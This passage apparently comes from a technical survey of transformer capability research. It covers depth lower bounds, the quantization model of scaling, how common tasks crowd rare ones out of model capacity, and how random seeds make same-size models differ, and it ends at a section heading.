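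In the proof, Chen and colleagues track the information passed between parts of the input in each layer. After every layer, they find a large set of possible tables that have all produced the same messages so far. After $L$ layers, some tables that require different answers still produce the same output at the last position.

The theorem is about very long inputs. It rules out an $L$-layer model only if

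$$H\,h\,p\;\le\;n^{1/2^{4L}}$$

where $h$ is the head dimension. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so even with a million tokens the right side is only 1.06. No real model is that small, so the theorem can't explain a failure in an experiment.

Without the causal mask, the table entries can attend to the query, and about $\log L$ layers are enough. A small model that writes down intermediate results needs only one layer, because it can do one lookup at a time. For $k$-hop induction, Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer model must write at least $k$ intermediate tokens unless it is very large.

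### Memorising, looking up and recognising patterns

In *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, Chen and Zou (2024) designed four tasks to test how many attention layers different abilities require. In the table, the number after the last arrow is the answer the model must give.

| Chen and Zou's name for the task | Example | Layers shown to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | aa → 1; ab → 2; ba → 3 (three separate inputs) | 1 |
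| Reasoning | a → 1, b → 2, a → 1 (one input) | 2 |
| Generalisation | aa → 1; bb → 1; ab → 2 (three separate inputs) | 2 |
| Contextual generalisation | aa → 1, ab → 2, bb → 1 (one input) | 3 |

In the reasoning task, the model finds an answer given earlier in the input, much as in induction. In the generalisation task, the label depends on the pattern of repeated tokens, whatever the tokens are. The last task combines the two, so the model has to recognise that bb has the same pattern as aa and then look up the answer for aa.

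Chen and Zou prove that a one-layer transformer can't solve either the reasoning task or the generalisation task, however many heads it has. The transformers they study have no feed-forward part and use each attention score directly as a weight, with negative scores set to zero. Because the weights aren't divided by their total, each token contributes to the output independently of the others.

This leads to the same contradiction as in the XOR proof. The inputs `aa` and `bb` together contain one `a` and one `b` in each position, and so do `ab` and `ba`. The outputs for the two pairs therefore have the same sum, so a linear classifier can't give the pairs different labels. In the reasoning task, the inputs `a → 1, b → 2, a` and `b → 1, a → 2, b` both have the answer 1. Swapping their final tokens leaves the sum of the outputs unchanged but makes both answers 2.

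The claim about heads depends on this unusual form of attention. With softmax attention, Chen and Zou extend the result for the reasoning task only to a single head. More softmax heads do help with the smallest pattern task, which is to separate aa and bb from ab and ba. This task is XOR, and two softmax heads with a linear classifier can compute it.

Their memorisation task is also easier than storing an arbitrary table, because every sequence has its own label. If sequences could share labels, XOR would count as a memorisation task, and a one-layer model of this kind would fail it.

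With two layers, one head per layer is enough for both reasoning and generalisation. For reasoning, the first layer copies each question to the position of its answer, and the second finds the matching question. For generalisation, the first layer marks which tokens are the same, so that AAB and CCD look alike, and the second turns this pattern into a label. The three-layer solution to the combined task first identifies the patterns, then copies them to the answers, then looks for a match. It uses two heads for each token in a pattern.

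#### Results from training

The trained models followed the same order. One-layer models learned the memorisation task but did no better than chance on the others. Two-layer models also learned the reasoning and generalisation tasks but did no better than chance on the combined task. Three-layer models learned the combined task too, and a four-layer model learned it faster.

The failure with two layers doesn't prove that the combined task needs three, and Chen and Zou leave that question open. For every task except memorisation, they also set the first layer to a suitable attention pattern before training, because even models with enough layers had trouble learning from random initial weights. The experiments are therefore little evidence of how often ordinary training would find these solutions.

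Extra heads made memorisation easier but hardly affected the other three tasks. On the combined task with four examples in each input, a three-layer model with one head in its last layer learned faster than models with more heads there. Chen and Zou suggest this is because larger models need more training steps. The difference between the tasks makes sense, because their one-layer solution to memorisation uses a separate head for each position, while a lookup needs an earlier layer to copy the right information first.

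They also propose a chain of three lookups as a harder task and suggest six layers for it, one to copy and one to match for each lookup. This is probably more than necessary, because in $k$-hop induction the model copies the previous tokens only once, and doubling needs four layers for three hops.

### Parity needs two layers

A one-layer transformer of fixed size can't compute parity for every input length, even though parity doesn't require a chain of lookups. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove this using average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs. Parity of $n$ bits has average sensitivity $n$, while any function that a one-layer transformer computes has average sensitivity of at most about $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$. Majority, which one layer can compute, comes close to this limit. With 100 bits, its average sensitivity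 is about 8, compared with 100 for parity.

As in the proof by Hsu and Xu, each head's output is a ratio of two linear expressions in the bits. The rest of the layer has a fixed size, so the layer's answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials whose degrees don't grow with $n$. Kane proved that flipping a bit rarely changes the sign of such a polynomial. This argument covers the ordinary feed-forward part, which Hsu and Xu's bound doesn't, but it gives no minimum size for a particular length.

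Two layers are enough to compute parity at any length, as Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network shows. A later two-layer construction works with a causal mask and avoids that network's length-dependent position signal, but it needs attention that selects only the highest-scoring positions and layer normalisation without the usual stabilising constant. Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoid all these requirements with four layers, so the minimum under more realistic conditions is two, three or four. Even four layers don't guarantee that training will succeed, as the failures on eight-bit parity showed.

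### Does every extra layer add something?

The results so far show that particular tasks need a second or third layer. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves more generally that, for any number of layers, deeper transformers can do things that transformers with that many layers can't. The proof covers transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

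Yang and colleagues translate these transformers into C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting. A program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, compare the counts, and use the result as the condition for another count. A program's depth is the number of counts nested inside one another, and it corresponds exactly to the number of layers.

A program of depth two can check whether brackets match. It first counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, which must be zero, and checks that the totals are equal at the end. Equal totals are not enough because a string such as `())(` has two brackets of each kind, but the third bracket closes one that was never opened.

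Yang and colleagues prove that deeper programs can recognise patterns that no shallower program can, so the same is true of the transformers. The result also holds with common position encodings. In experiments on a family of tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, the theory predicted how many layers models without position encodings needed to handle longer inputs than those in training.

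A program's length affects how wide a transformer must be, not how deep. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) explains that a transformer can implement a C-RASP program with a width of about twice the number of variables in the program, though more efficient encodings may need less. A long program with little nesting can therefore run on a wide, shallow model, but extra width can't replace the layers that a fixed-precision transformer needs to run the most deeply nested programs at every input length.

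### Depth or width for the same number of parameters

Because matrix weights grow with the square of the width, one layer of width 256 costs as much as four layers of width 128.

For $k$-hop induction, adding layers is a better use of parameters than adding width and heads. Sanford and colleagues repeated their experiment with the width doubled to 256 and the number of heads doubled to eight. This helped about as much as adding one layer but added far more parameters.

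| Narrow model (width 128) | Parameters | Wide model with similar accuracy (width 256) | Parameters | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 611,712 | 2 layers | 1,613,312 | 2.6 |
| 4 layers | 809,984 | 3 layers | 2,403,072 | 3.0 |
| 5 layers | 1,008,256 | 4 layers | 3,192,832 | 3.2 |
| 6 layers | 1,206,528 | 5 layers | 3,982,592 | 3.3 |

The models in each row differ in parameter count, but depth clearly helped more than width. The six-layer narrow model learned up to 16 hops. The two-layer wide model had a third more parameters than that but was only about as good as a three-layer narrow one, which learned two hops. An eight-layer model of width 128 would match the wide model's size almost exactly and have enough layers for 64 hops, though Sanford and colleagues didn't train one.

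The head dimension was 32 in both series, so the wider models also had more heads, and the experiment can't separate the effect of width from the effect of head count. Width may also have helped more here than it would on longer inputs, because a vector with 256 components can hold a large part of a 100-token sequence. When the researchers limited training to 1,000 or 3,000 sequences, deeper models also generalised better than shallower ones.

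Counting can favour a wider, shallower model. A single layer of width 256 can give each of 200 different tokens its own dimension for counting. Four layers of width 128 have too few dimensions for this and would need a more delicate method, such as converting attention weights into counts. Tasks that combine several independent searches, like the four maxima in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, also suit a wide layer with several heads, because the heads can run the searches in parallel.

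## Task frequency: why rare tasks tend to appear only in larger models

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on one task, or on a few tasks with similar frequencies. In text and other natural data, some tasks are thousands of times more common than others. A small model trained on such a mixture may never learn a rare task that it would learn easily if trained on that task alone.

### Learning skills from most to least frequent

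Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a simple account of how this happens. They assume that good predictions depend on many separate skills, each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful skills first, which here means the most frequent ones. The frequencies follow a power law, so the $k$-th most common skill is needed with probability

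$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The exponent $\alpha>0$ sets how quickly the frequencies fall. Dividing by $\zeta(\alpha+1)$, the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that each example needs exactly one skill, and that the average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is $b$ on examples whose skill is missing and $a$ on the others. A model with the $n$ most common skills then has an average loss of

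$$L_n=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\approx\;a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The last step replaces the sum with the integral of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ from $n$ to infinity, which is $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$. The part of the loss that learning more skills could remove therefore falls as a power of $n$, the number of skills already learned.

If frequency is proportional to $1/k^2$, then $\alpha=1$ and $\zeta(2)=\pi^2/6\approx1.645$. For the ten most common skills, the sum $1+1/4+1/9+\dots+1/100$ is about 1.550. These skills cover $1.550/1.645$, or 94.2%, of all examples, so a model that learns only these skills leaves 5.8% unsolved.

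| Skills learned | Examples left unsolved | Frequency of the last skill learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 1 in 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1 in 164 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1 in 16,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 1 in 1.6 million |

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters has room for ten times as many skills. The number of skills grows more slowly with training data. If learning a skill takes at least $\tau$ examples, $D$ training examples are enough only for skills with $Dp_k\ge\tau$, and the number of these skills grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. When $\alpha=1$, learning ten times as many skills therefore takes a hundred times as much data.

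### Five hundred parity tasks in one network

To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to compute the parity of its own set of three task bits. For example, if control bit 2 is on and subtask 2 uses task bits 5, 40 and 71, the answer is the parity of those three bits.

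The frequency of subtask $i$ was proportional to $i^{-1.4}$, so $\alpha$ was 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 34% of the examples and the rarest about 1 in 17,000.

Michaud and colleagues used a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, not a transformer. It resembled the feed-forward part of a single transformer layer and had no attention. They varied the hidden layer from 10 to 500 units and trained each network for 200,000 steps on batches of 20,000 new examples.

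Wider networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask had its own approximate threshold width, and only networks wider than that solved it. But the average loss fell smoothly with width, because it combined hundreds of sudden improvements at different widths.

The results matched the theory only approximately. According to the formula, loss should fall as a power of the number of parameters, with the same exponent $\alpha$ that sets the task frequencies. When Michaud and colleagues tried other values of $\alpha$, loss fell more slowly than predicted for small $\alpha$ and faster for large $\alpha$. They suggest that size may affect both how well training works and how much a network can hold. The order in which tasks were learned was also noisier across widths than across amounts of data, possibly because each network started from different random weights.

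#### How much room one subtask takes

Three hidden units are enough to represent one subtask. If $s$ of its three bits are ones, then

$$s-2\max(0,\,s-1)+2\max(0,\,s-2)$$

is 0, 1, 0 and 1 for $s=0,1,2,3$, which is the parity. A large weight on the control bit can keep the three units at zero whenever another subtask is active.

Trained networks use slightly more hidden units per subtask. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) found that about four fitted their results. At that rate, a network of width 10 has room for two subtasks and one of width 500 for 125. With the frequencies Michaud and colleagues used, 52% of examples would remain unsolved at width 10 and 5% at width 500. These estimates are only rough, because Nam and colleagues used five subtasks and 32 task bits.

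#### Repetition with a transformer

Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer on five such subtasks, but they varied only its training time. The time before the transformer began to improve on the $k$-th subtask was inversely proportional to the subtask's frequency. It grew as $k^{1.9}$, so the fifth subtask took about 21 times as long as the first. This confirms that transformers of one size learn more frequent subtasks first, but it doesn't show that a wider transformer learns more subtasks. The best evidence for that comes from a later experiment with other tasks.

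### Too little room or too few examples

A model can fail to learn a rare task because it has no capacity left for it or because it has seen too few examples. The work of Nam and colleagues makes it possible to quantify both limits.

Their simplified model is

$$f=\sum_k a_k b_k g_k$$

where $g_k$ is a built-in function that gives the right answer for skill $k$ and zero for every other skill. Training only has to adjust the two numbers $a_k$ and $b_k$, both of which start close to zero. The gradient for each is proportional to the other, so progress is slow until one of them has grown, and then speeds up. If the product has to reach $S$ and starts at $r$, training at learning rate $\eta$ gets halfway there after a time of

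$$T_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(S/r-1)}{2\,\eta\,p_k\,S}$$

A skill that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as long.

A real network has to learn $g_k$ itself. Nam and colleagues allowed for this with one constant for training time, one for data and one for width. They fitted the constants to a network trained on a single skill, then used them to predict when networks would learn each of five skills, and the predictions were close. Each skill needed four hidden units and about 800 examples in a training set that the network could go through repeatedly. The table applies these two constants to the five skills, whose frequencies were proportional to $k^{-1.6}$.

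| Skill | Share of examples | Training set containing 800 examples of it | Width with room for it and all commoner skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 6% | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 5% | 17,700 | 20 |

The width a skill requires depends on how many skills are more common, not on how rare it is. If the fifth most common skill became ten times rarer but remained fifth, it would still need a width of 20, though the training set would have to be about ten times larger. This only holds if every skill takes the same amount of capacity and can be learned completely, so that the network eventually has nothing more to gain from it.

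When a model fails a rare task after a short run, it is easy to overlook that it may have seen too few examples. Suppose a task makes up 1 in 10,000 training examples and each step uses a batch of 256. The task then appears about once every 39 steps, or 256 times in 10,000 steps. If learning it takes 800 examples, the run has to last about 31,000 steps. A model that fails after 10,000 steps may still be large enough to learn the task.

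In the experiment with 500 subtasks, even the rarest appeared about once per batch and 230,000 times in the whole run, so there were plenty of examples of each. Training time may still have mattered. Michaud and colleagues found that a subtask with frequency $p$ took a number of steps proportional to $p^{-0.81}$, so the rarest would take over a thousand times as many steps as the most common. This is less than the simplified model predicts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) attributes such speedups to adaptive optimisers like Adam, which rescale each weight's updates. In its "domino" model, skills are learned one after another at even intervals, so the tenth is learned after ten times as many steps as the first, however rare it is.

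#### Experiments that separate the two

The most direct test is to train the same small model for much longer on new examples. If it learns the rare task, the original run was too short. If it stops improving and still fails, more examples won't help. Training the same model on the rare task alone then shows whether the task is too hard for a model of that size or the other tasks prevent the model from learning it.

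Making the model larger is a weaker test. Michaud and colleagues point out that larger networks also learn more from the same data, so a larger model may succeed because it needs fewer examples. Making the rare task more common doesn't separate the explanations either, because it both supplies more examples and makes the task more worthwhile to learn.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained small networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 tasks. Every network could learn each task when trained on it alone. After 100,000 steps on the mixture, the narrow networks still did poorly on the rare tasks, and training up to ten times longer didn't reduce the loss. In this setting, the narrow networks lacked the capacity to learn the whole mixture.

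Huang and colleagues also argue that something similar must happen in large language models. A widely used formula gives a model's loss as a constant plus $A/N^{0.34}+B/D^{0.28}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of data. Unlimited data removes only the last term. If the larger model's compute is split optimally between size and data, its data term is about 1.2 times its size term, so a smaller model with unlimited data can match its loss only with at least about a tenth as many parameters. But Huang and colleagues note that the formula may not hold for unlimited data, and a gap in total loss doesn't show which tasks the smaller model is missing.

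### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

The tasks in the mixture of 32 are less all-or-nothing than parity. Each is a regression task that asks for several numbers, and each number depends on a different feature of the input. A network of width $N$ compresses the whole input into $N$ numbers, so it can keep at most $N$ features across all tasks. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network keeps those with the highest utility:

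$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of its $j$-th feature, defined as how much the feature reduces the loss on that task.

A common task with many features can fill a small network by itself. Suppose it makes up 99% of the examples and its features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 1% and has a single feature of strength 1. A feature's utility is its strength times the frequency of its task, so the rare feature has a utility of 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has a utility of $0.99/81\approx0.012$ and its tenth has $0.0099$. The best network therefore represents only the common task up to width 9 and adds the rare feature at width 10. If the rare task made up only 1 in 10,000 examples, the best network would first include it at width 100.

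In this case, the width required to learn the rarer task depends on its frequency as well as its rank. Only one task is more common in both versions, but that task always has another feature to learn, and the rarer the other task is, the more of those features are worth learning first.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for language models trained on web text with a small share of fact-rich data. It treats the allocation of model capacity as a knapsack problem, in which capacity goes to whatever reduces the loss most. If the share of fact-rich data is below a threshold, the best allocation gives the facts no capacity. This threshold follows a power law in model size, so a small amount of specialised data can help a larger model but not a small one.

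#### Forgetting between examples

These arguments describe the best solution for a given size. Huang and colleagues also studied why training fails to keep a rare task in a narrow network. Examples of the rare task change the weights, but so do examples of common tasks, as long as the network can still improve on them. In a narrow network, these updates erase what the rare examples added. A wide network learns most of what the common tasks require, so their updates become weak and erase less.

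Researchers left the rare task out of training for a fixed number of steps, up to 1,280 in the plotted example, and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch. The total number of rare examples stayed the same. In narrow networks, the signal for the rare task rose after each such batch and fell almost to zero before the next. Wider networks kept more of the signal each time and gradually learned the task. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but they hurt narrow ones much more.

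#### Language models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo transformers with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with examples of an artificial task inserted. The task was either comparing two tokens according to a hidden order or modular addition. Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens, which gives 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing.

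Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did, both on the training pairs and on new ones. For addition, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies did well on new pairs.

The gap experiment gave a similar result. The researchers inserted $G$ examples of the comparison task every $G$ batches, which kept the total number of examples the same. A gap of 100 led to a higher loss than a gap of 1, while short gaps made almost no difference. They then measured how much the gradient from ordinary text overlapped with the gradient for the task in the weights most involved in the task, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. The overlap averaged about 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings from batch to batch, and was close to zero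 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

These results are good evidence that frequency and size interact in transformers, but they don't fully show whether small models missed rare tasks because they lacked capacity or because they saw too few examples. The runs lasted about 50,000 steps, so a model saw only about 5,000 examples of a task at the lowest frequency. Huang and colleagues didn't test language models trained far beyond the usual length, and a small one might have learned some of the missing tasks later. Width also wasn't the only difference between the models, since the larger ones had more attention heads and the smallest had 8 layers while the others had 16.

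### Repetition and the wait before learning starts

Other properties of the data besides the number of examples also affect how long a task takes to learn. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where an attention head has to focus on one or a few tokens, as in retrieval and induction. The loss on such tasks often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

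A simple model can explain the delay. The input consists of $T$ random vectors with $d$ components, and the answer is a fixed linear transformation of one of them. Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant vector has a weight of only $1/T$, and the training signal for the transformation is weak. Until the model has learned part of the transformation, training also does little to shift attention toward the relevant vector. Once attention and the learned transformation start to improve, each speeds up the other. The length of the flat period is proportional to $T\sqrt d$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

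Repetition shortens this period. If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in the same input, its initial weight is $B/T$, and the wait is $B$ times shorter. It also helps to use the same relevant vector in many different examples. If this happens with probability $p$, the wait is shorter by a factor of

$$\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}$$

With 64 components and $p=0.5$, the factor is about 4. The model first learns the transformation for the repeated vector, which directs its attention to the right position, and then learns the rest faster.

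Transformers with two layers and four heads behaved in much the same way, though with different exponents. Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers on associative recall, where the input lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair, and the model has to return its partner. The time before accuracy reached 5% was proportional to

$$N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

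so doubling the number of pairs made the wait almost five times longer. Repeating the requested pair within an input sped up learning by a factor of up to 4, and asking about the same two tokens more often across inputs sped it up by a factor of up to 2, even on test data without repetition. Too much repetition led to shortcuts, such as always returning the most frequent partner in the input.

Two tasks with the same frequency can therefore become learnable at very different times. If training ends during the flat period, the model's accuracy is the same as that of a model too small to learn the task. The theory is about training time and doesn't predict how the length of the flat period changes with model size. Zucchet and colleagues add that studies of large language models usually plot abilities against total computation, which increases with both model size and training time, so it is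 often unclear which of the two made a new ability appear.

### When a common task comes after a rare one

Frequency sets the order of learning only if the tasks are otherwise similar. Michaud and colleagues' 500 subtasks were all parities of three bits, so only frequency distinguished them. Under Huang and colleagues' utility rule, a network can learn a rare task first if the task is simple enough. Suppose a common task makes up 80% of the examples and depends on 20 features, each worth a twentieth of its loss. Each feature then has a utility of $0.8/20=0.04$. If a rare task makes up the other 20% and depends on one feature, that feature has a utility of 0.2. A network of width 5 would solve the rare task completely but remove only a fifth of the loss on the common one.

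The results for the two tasks inserted into the OLMo models, addition and comparison, support the same conclusion. When Huang and colleagues compared how well models of different sizes represented each task, they inserted addition far more often than comparison. The tasks' representations also differ in complexity. Comparison needs only one direction in the model's vectors to store the order of the tokens, while addition needs several periodic features. But Huang and colleagues varied complexity systematically only in the regression experiments, because they had no good measure of it for natural tasks.

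Parity gives a more extreme comparison. Nam and colleagues trained a transformer that learned a three-bit parity from about 3% of its training data. Altabaa and colleagues trained theirs only on the parity of eight bits, and its accuracy stayed close to chance. The two experiments also differ in training time and design, so this isn't a controlled test, but it does show that other factors can outweigh a thirtyfold difference in frequency.

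The quantization model leaves out the possibility that skills build on each other. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) adds this to multitask sparse parity by allowing several control bits to be on at once. With two on, the answer is the parity of both sets of bits together, usually six bits instead of three. A network that has learned both parts only has to combine them, so how quickly it learns the combination may depend more on how common the parts are than on how common the combination is.

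Language models show a similar dependence. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked when models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, reached fixed accuracy levels on a set of tasks. The tasks came in much the same order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and composite tasks mostly came after their component tasks. This order was measured within training runs, so it doesn't directly show the order in which tasks appear as model size increases.

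In some data, uneven frequencies hardly matter. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) trained four-layer transformers on sequences generated by four levels of rules, where each symbol expands into symbols of the level below. Making some of the lowest-level rules much more common than others did not change how quickly the loss eventually fell with more data, even when only one lowest-level rule was used for each symbol. Learning the higher levels was the hard part, and the frequencies of the lowest-level rules had little effect on how hard it was.

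A task can become easier to learn when it becomes rarer. When Both and colleagues added maximum and median to the training data, addition made up a smaller share of the examples, but smaller models could learn it than before. The quantization model predicts that addition would instead require a larger model, because it assumes that the added tasks only take up capacity.

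## Chance in training: why models of the same size differ

Two transformers with the same architecture, trained for the same number of steps on the same kind of data, can end up with different abilities because their random seeds differ. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained 100 two-layer models to sort 16 different numbers. All of them learned to do this, but only 26 found a solution that also works on longer lists. Every run used the training data in the same order, so the runs differed only in their random starting weights.

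The share of successful runs also depends on choices other than model size. In the experiment above, the starting weights in both layers had a typical size of 0.01. When Gatmiry and colleagues raised this to 0.013 in the second layer alone, all 100 models found the solution that works on longer lists. When they raised it to 0.012 in the first layer alone, none of the models found that solution.

### Two clusters of scores

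In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers with different seeds at each of more than a dozen sizes to measure how the chance of success changes with size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Markers in the input showed which digits belonged together, and the models wrote the answer starting from the last digit. One series of models had six layers and 1 to 12 heads of dimension 64, so extra heads also made the model wider. The other had a fixed width of 512 and 1 to 12 layers.

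At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one for runs that mostly failed and one for runs that mostly succeeded. Larger models had more runs in the upper cluster, and those runs were also more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, which could have exaggerated the gap. A model that gets each of 40 digits right 95% of the time, independently, gets only 13% of whole answers right. At 99% per digit, it gets 67%. The researchers therefore also recorded the highest loss on any single digit of each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The runs still formed two clusters by this measure.

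Similar clusters appear in a larger language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Researchers made 80 versions by replacing its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued training each one on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. One cluster scored near 0% on the questions, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing among four answers. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher. The clusters mainly separate models that learned to answer in the required format from models that didn't, so they are weak evidence of differences in knowledge. The 80 models also shared all their other starting weights, which probably makes them more alike than 80 models trained from scratch.

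### What an average over seeds can hide

Suppose failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 90%, and the share of successful runs rises steadily with model size. The table shows how scores would appear to change with size under different ways of combining the runs.

| Share of runs that succeed | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy | Chance that at least one of five runs succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
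| 20% | 22% | 5% | 67% |
| 40% | 39% | 5% | 92% |
| 60% | 56% | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The mean score rises smoothly with size, although no individual model scores near it. The median score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second and third sizes, which looks like a threshold, although the chance of success only rises from 40% to 60%. A researcher who reports the best of five runs would probably find success at the smallest size. With only one run per size, the jump would appear at a size that depends on luck.

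Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the mean and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually. They also plotted a curve for each seed number across model sizes, and some curves rose steadily while others jumped. But the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

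Averaging over runs can also hide a real threshold. Runs first succeeded in models with two heads in one series and three layers in the other, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues take the smallest successful sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The evidence for a minimum is strong but not conclusive, because with a true success rate of 0.5%, there is still a 37% chance that all 200 runs fail.

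This minimum applies to a solution that also works on inputs longer than those in training. Such a solution may need more capacity than the training task itself. On a second task, counting up from one number to another, one-layer models of every width were nearly perfect at training lengths, but all failed at length 60, twice the longest training sequence.

#### When wider models succeed less often

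The counting task also shows that a larger model can be less likely to succeed. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 four-layer models at each of several widths. As width increased, mean accuracy at length 60 fell and then rose. Among the runs that scored above 50%, however, accuracy improved throughout, so mean accuracy fell because fewer runs succeeded.

Gatmiry and colleagues saw a similar effect in sorting. Every model of width 32 learned the solution that works on longer lists, and no model of width 80 did. They suggest that wider models can distinguish numbers with smaller weights, which makes it easier to reach a solution that uses only one of the two attention layers. A wider model has at least as much capacity as a narrow one, so a lack of capacity can't explain either result.

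### When an ability appears during training

In the addition and counting experiments, the failed runs had learned the task at the lengths used in training. A run can also fail because it stops before the model has learned anything. If learning time varies by seed and every run has the same number of steps, some runs will succeed and others will fail, even if all of them would have succeeded with more steps.

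*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this timing in Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The study used models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each from a different random seed. Nine of the ten runs at each size come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025).

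Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying test, the prompt contained a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely output.

All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy. At smaller sizes, some models learned to copy and others still had not after 143,000 steps. Models of the same size learned at very different times, but larger models learned earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the correct token usually stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between two checkpoints.

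Broad benchmarks hide much of this variation. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters whose training loss had spiked. But models with different seeds often gave different answers. On two sets of science questions, their agreement was about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

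The Pythia runs can't show whether starting weights or data order caused these differences, because each seed changed both.

#### Transplanting attention patterns

To find out what changed when an ability appeared, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that answered correctly with the one before it. They ran the same prompt through both models and copied the later model's attention pattern into the earlier one, one head at a time. The earlier model kept its own value vectors and all its other weights. They then selected the 16 heads whose patterns most raised the probability of the correct token, and transplanted all 16 patterns together.

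The transplant recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. In the copying test, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token the model had to copy. The model needed both heads, as in the induction circuit. Transplants also worked for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

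The experiment shows that the earlier model could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right tokens, but not why they hadn't done so before. An attention pattern that points to the token to copy contains most of the answer, so it isn't surprising that it helps. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the prompt being tested. As a check, they compared the heads selected for different copying prompts in the largest model. On average, 23% of the heads selected for either of two prompts were selected for both, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

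### Tasks with a known attention pattern

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues turned to two artificial tasks that do. In the linear map task, the input is a row of $S$ bits, and the model has to write a second row of $S$ bits. Each new bit is the parity of $s$ fixed positions in the first row:

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{S}A_{ij}\,x_j \bmod 2$$

The matrix $A$ contains $s$ ones in each row and stays the same throughout a training run. If the first row of $A$ selects positions 1, 3 and 4, the input 1 0 1 1 gives $y_1=1$, because those positions hold three ones, an odd number. The task therefore consists of $S$ sparse parities, and the correct attention pattern for each one spreads attention equally over its $s$ positions.

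A one-layer model with width 128 and eight heads learned a map with $S=16$ and $s=3$ in a series of jumps, and at each jump the loss on one output bit fell to zero. In the jump that Baherwani and colleagues examined most closely, two heads switched from attending almost uniformly to attending to the positions needed for that bit. Models with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

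The second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change step by step. A table determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With four colours, the table has 64 entries. The researchers drew one of 256 such tables for each sequence but did not give the model the table, so it had to infer the entries from earlier rows. The attention pattern for finding the three relevant cells is simple and always the same, but the model must still find them in a long sequence.

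#### Why long inputs and half-full patterns are hardest

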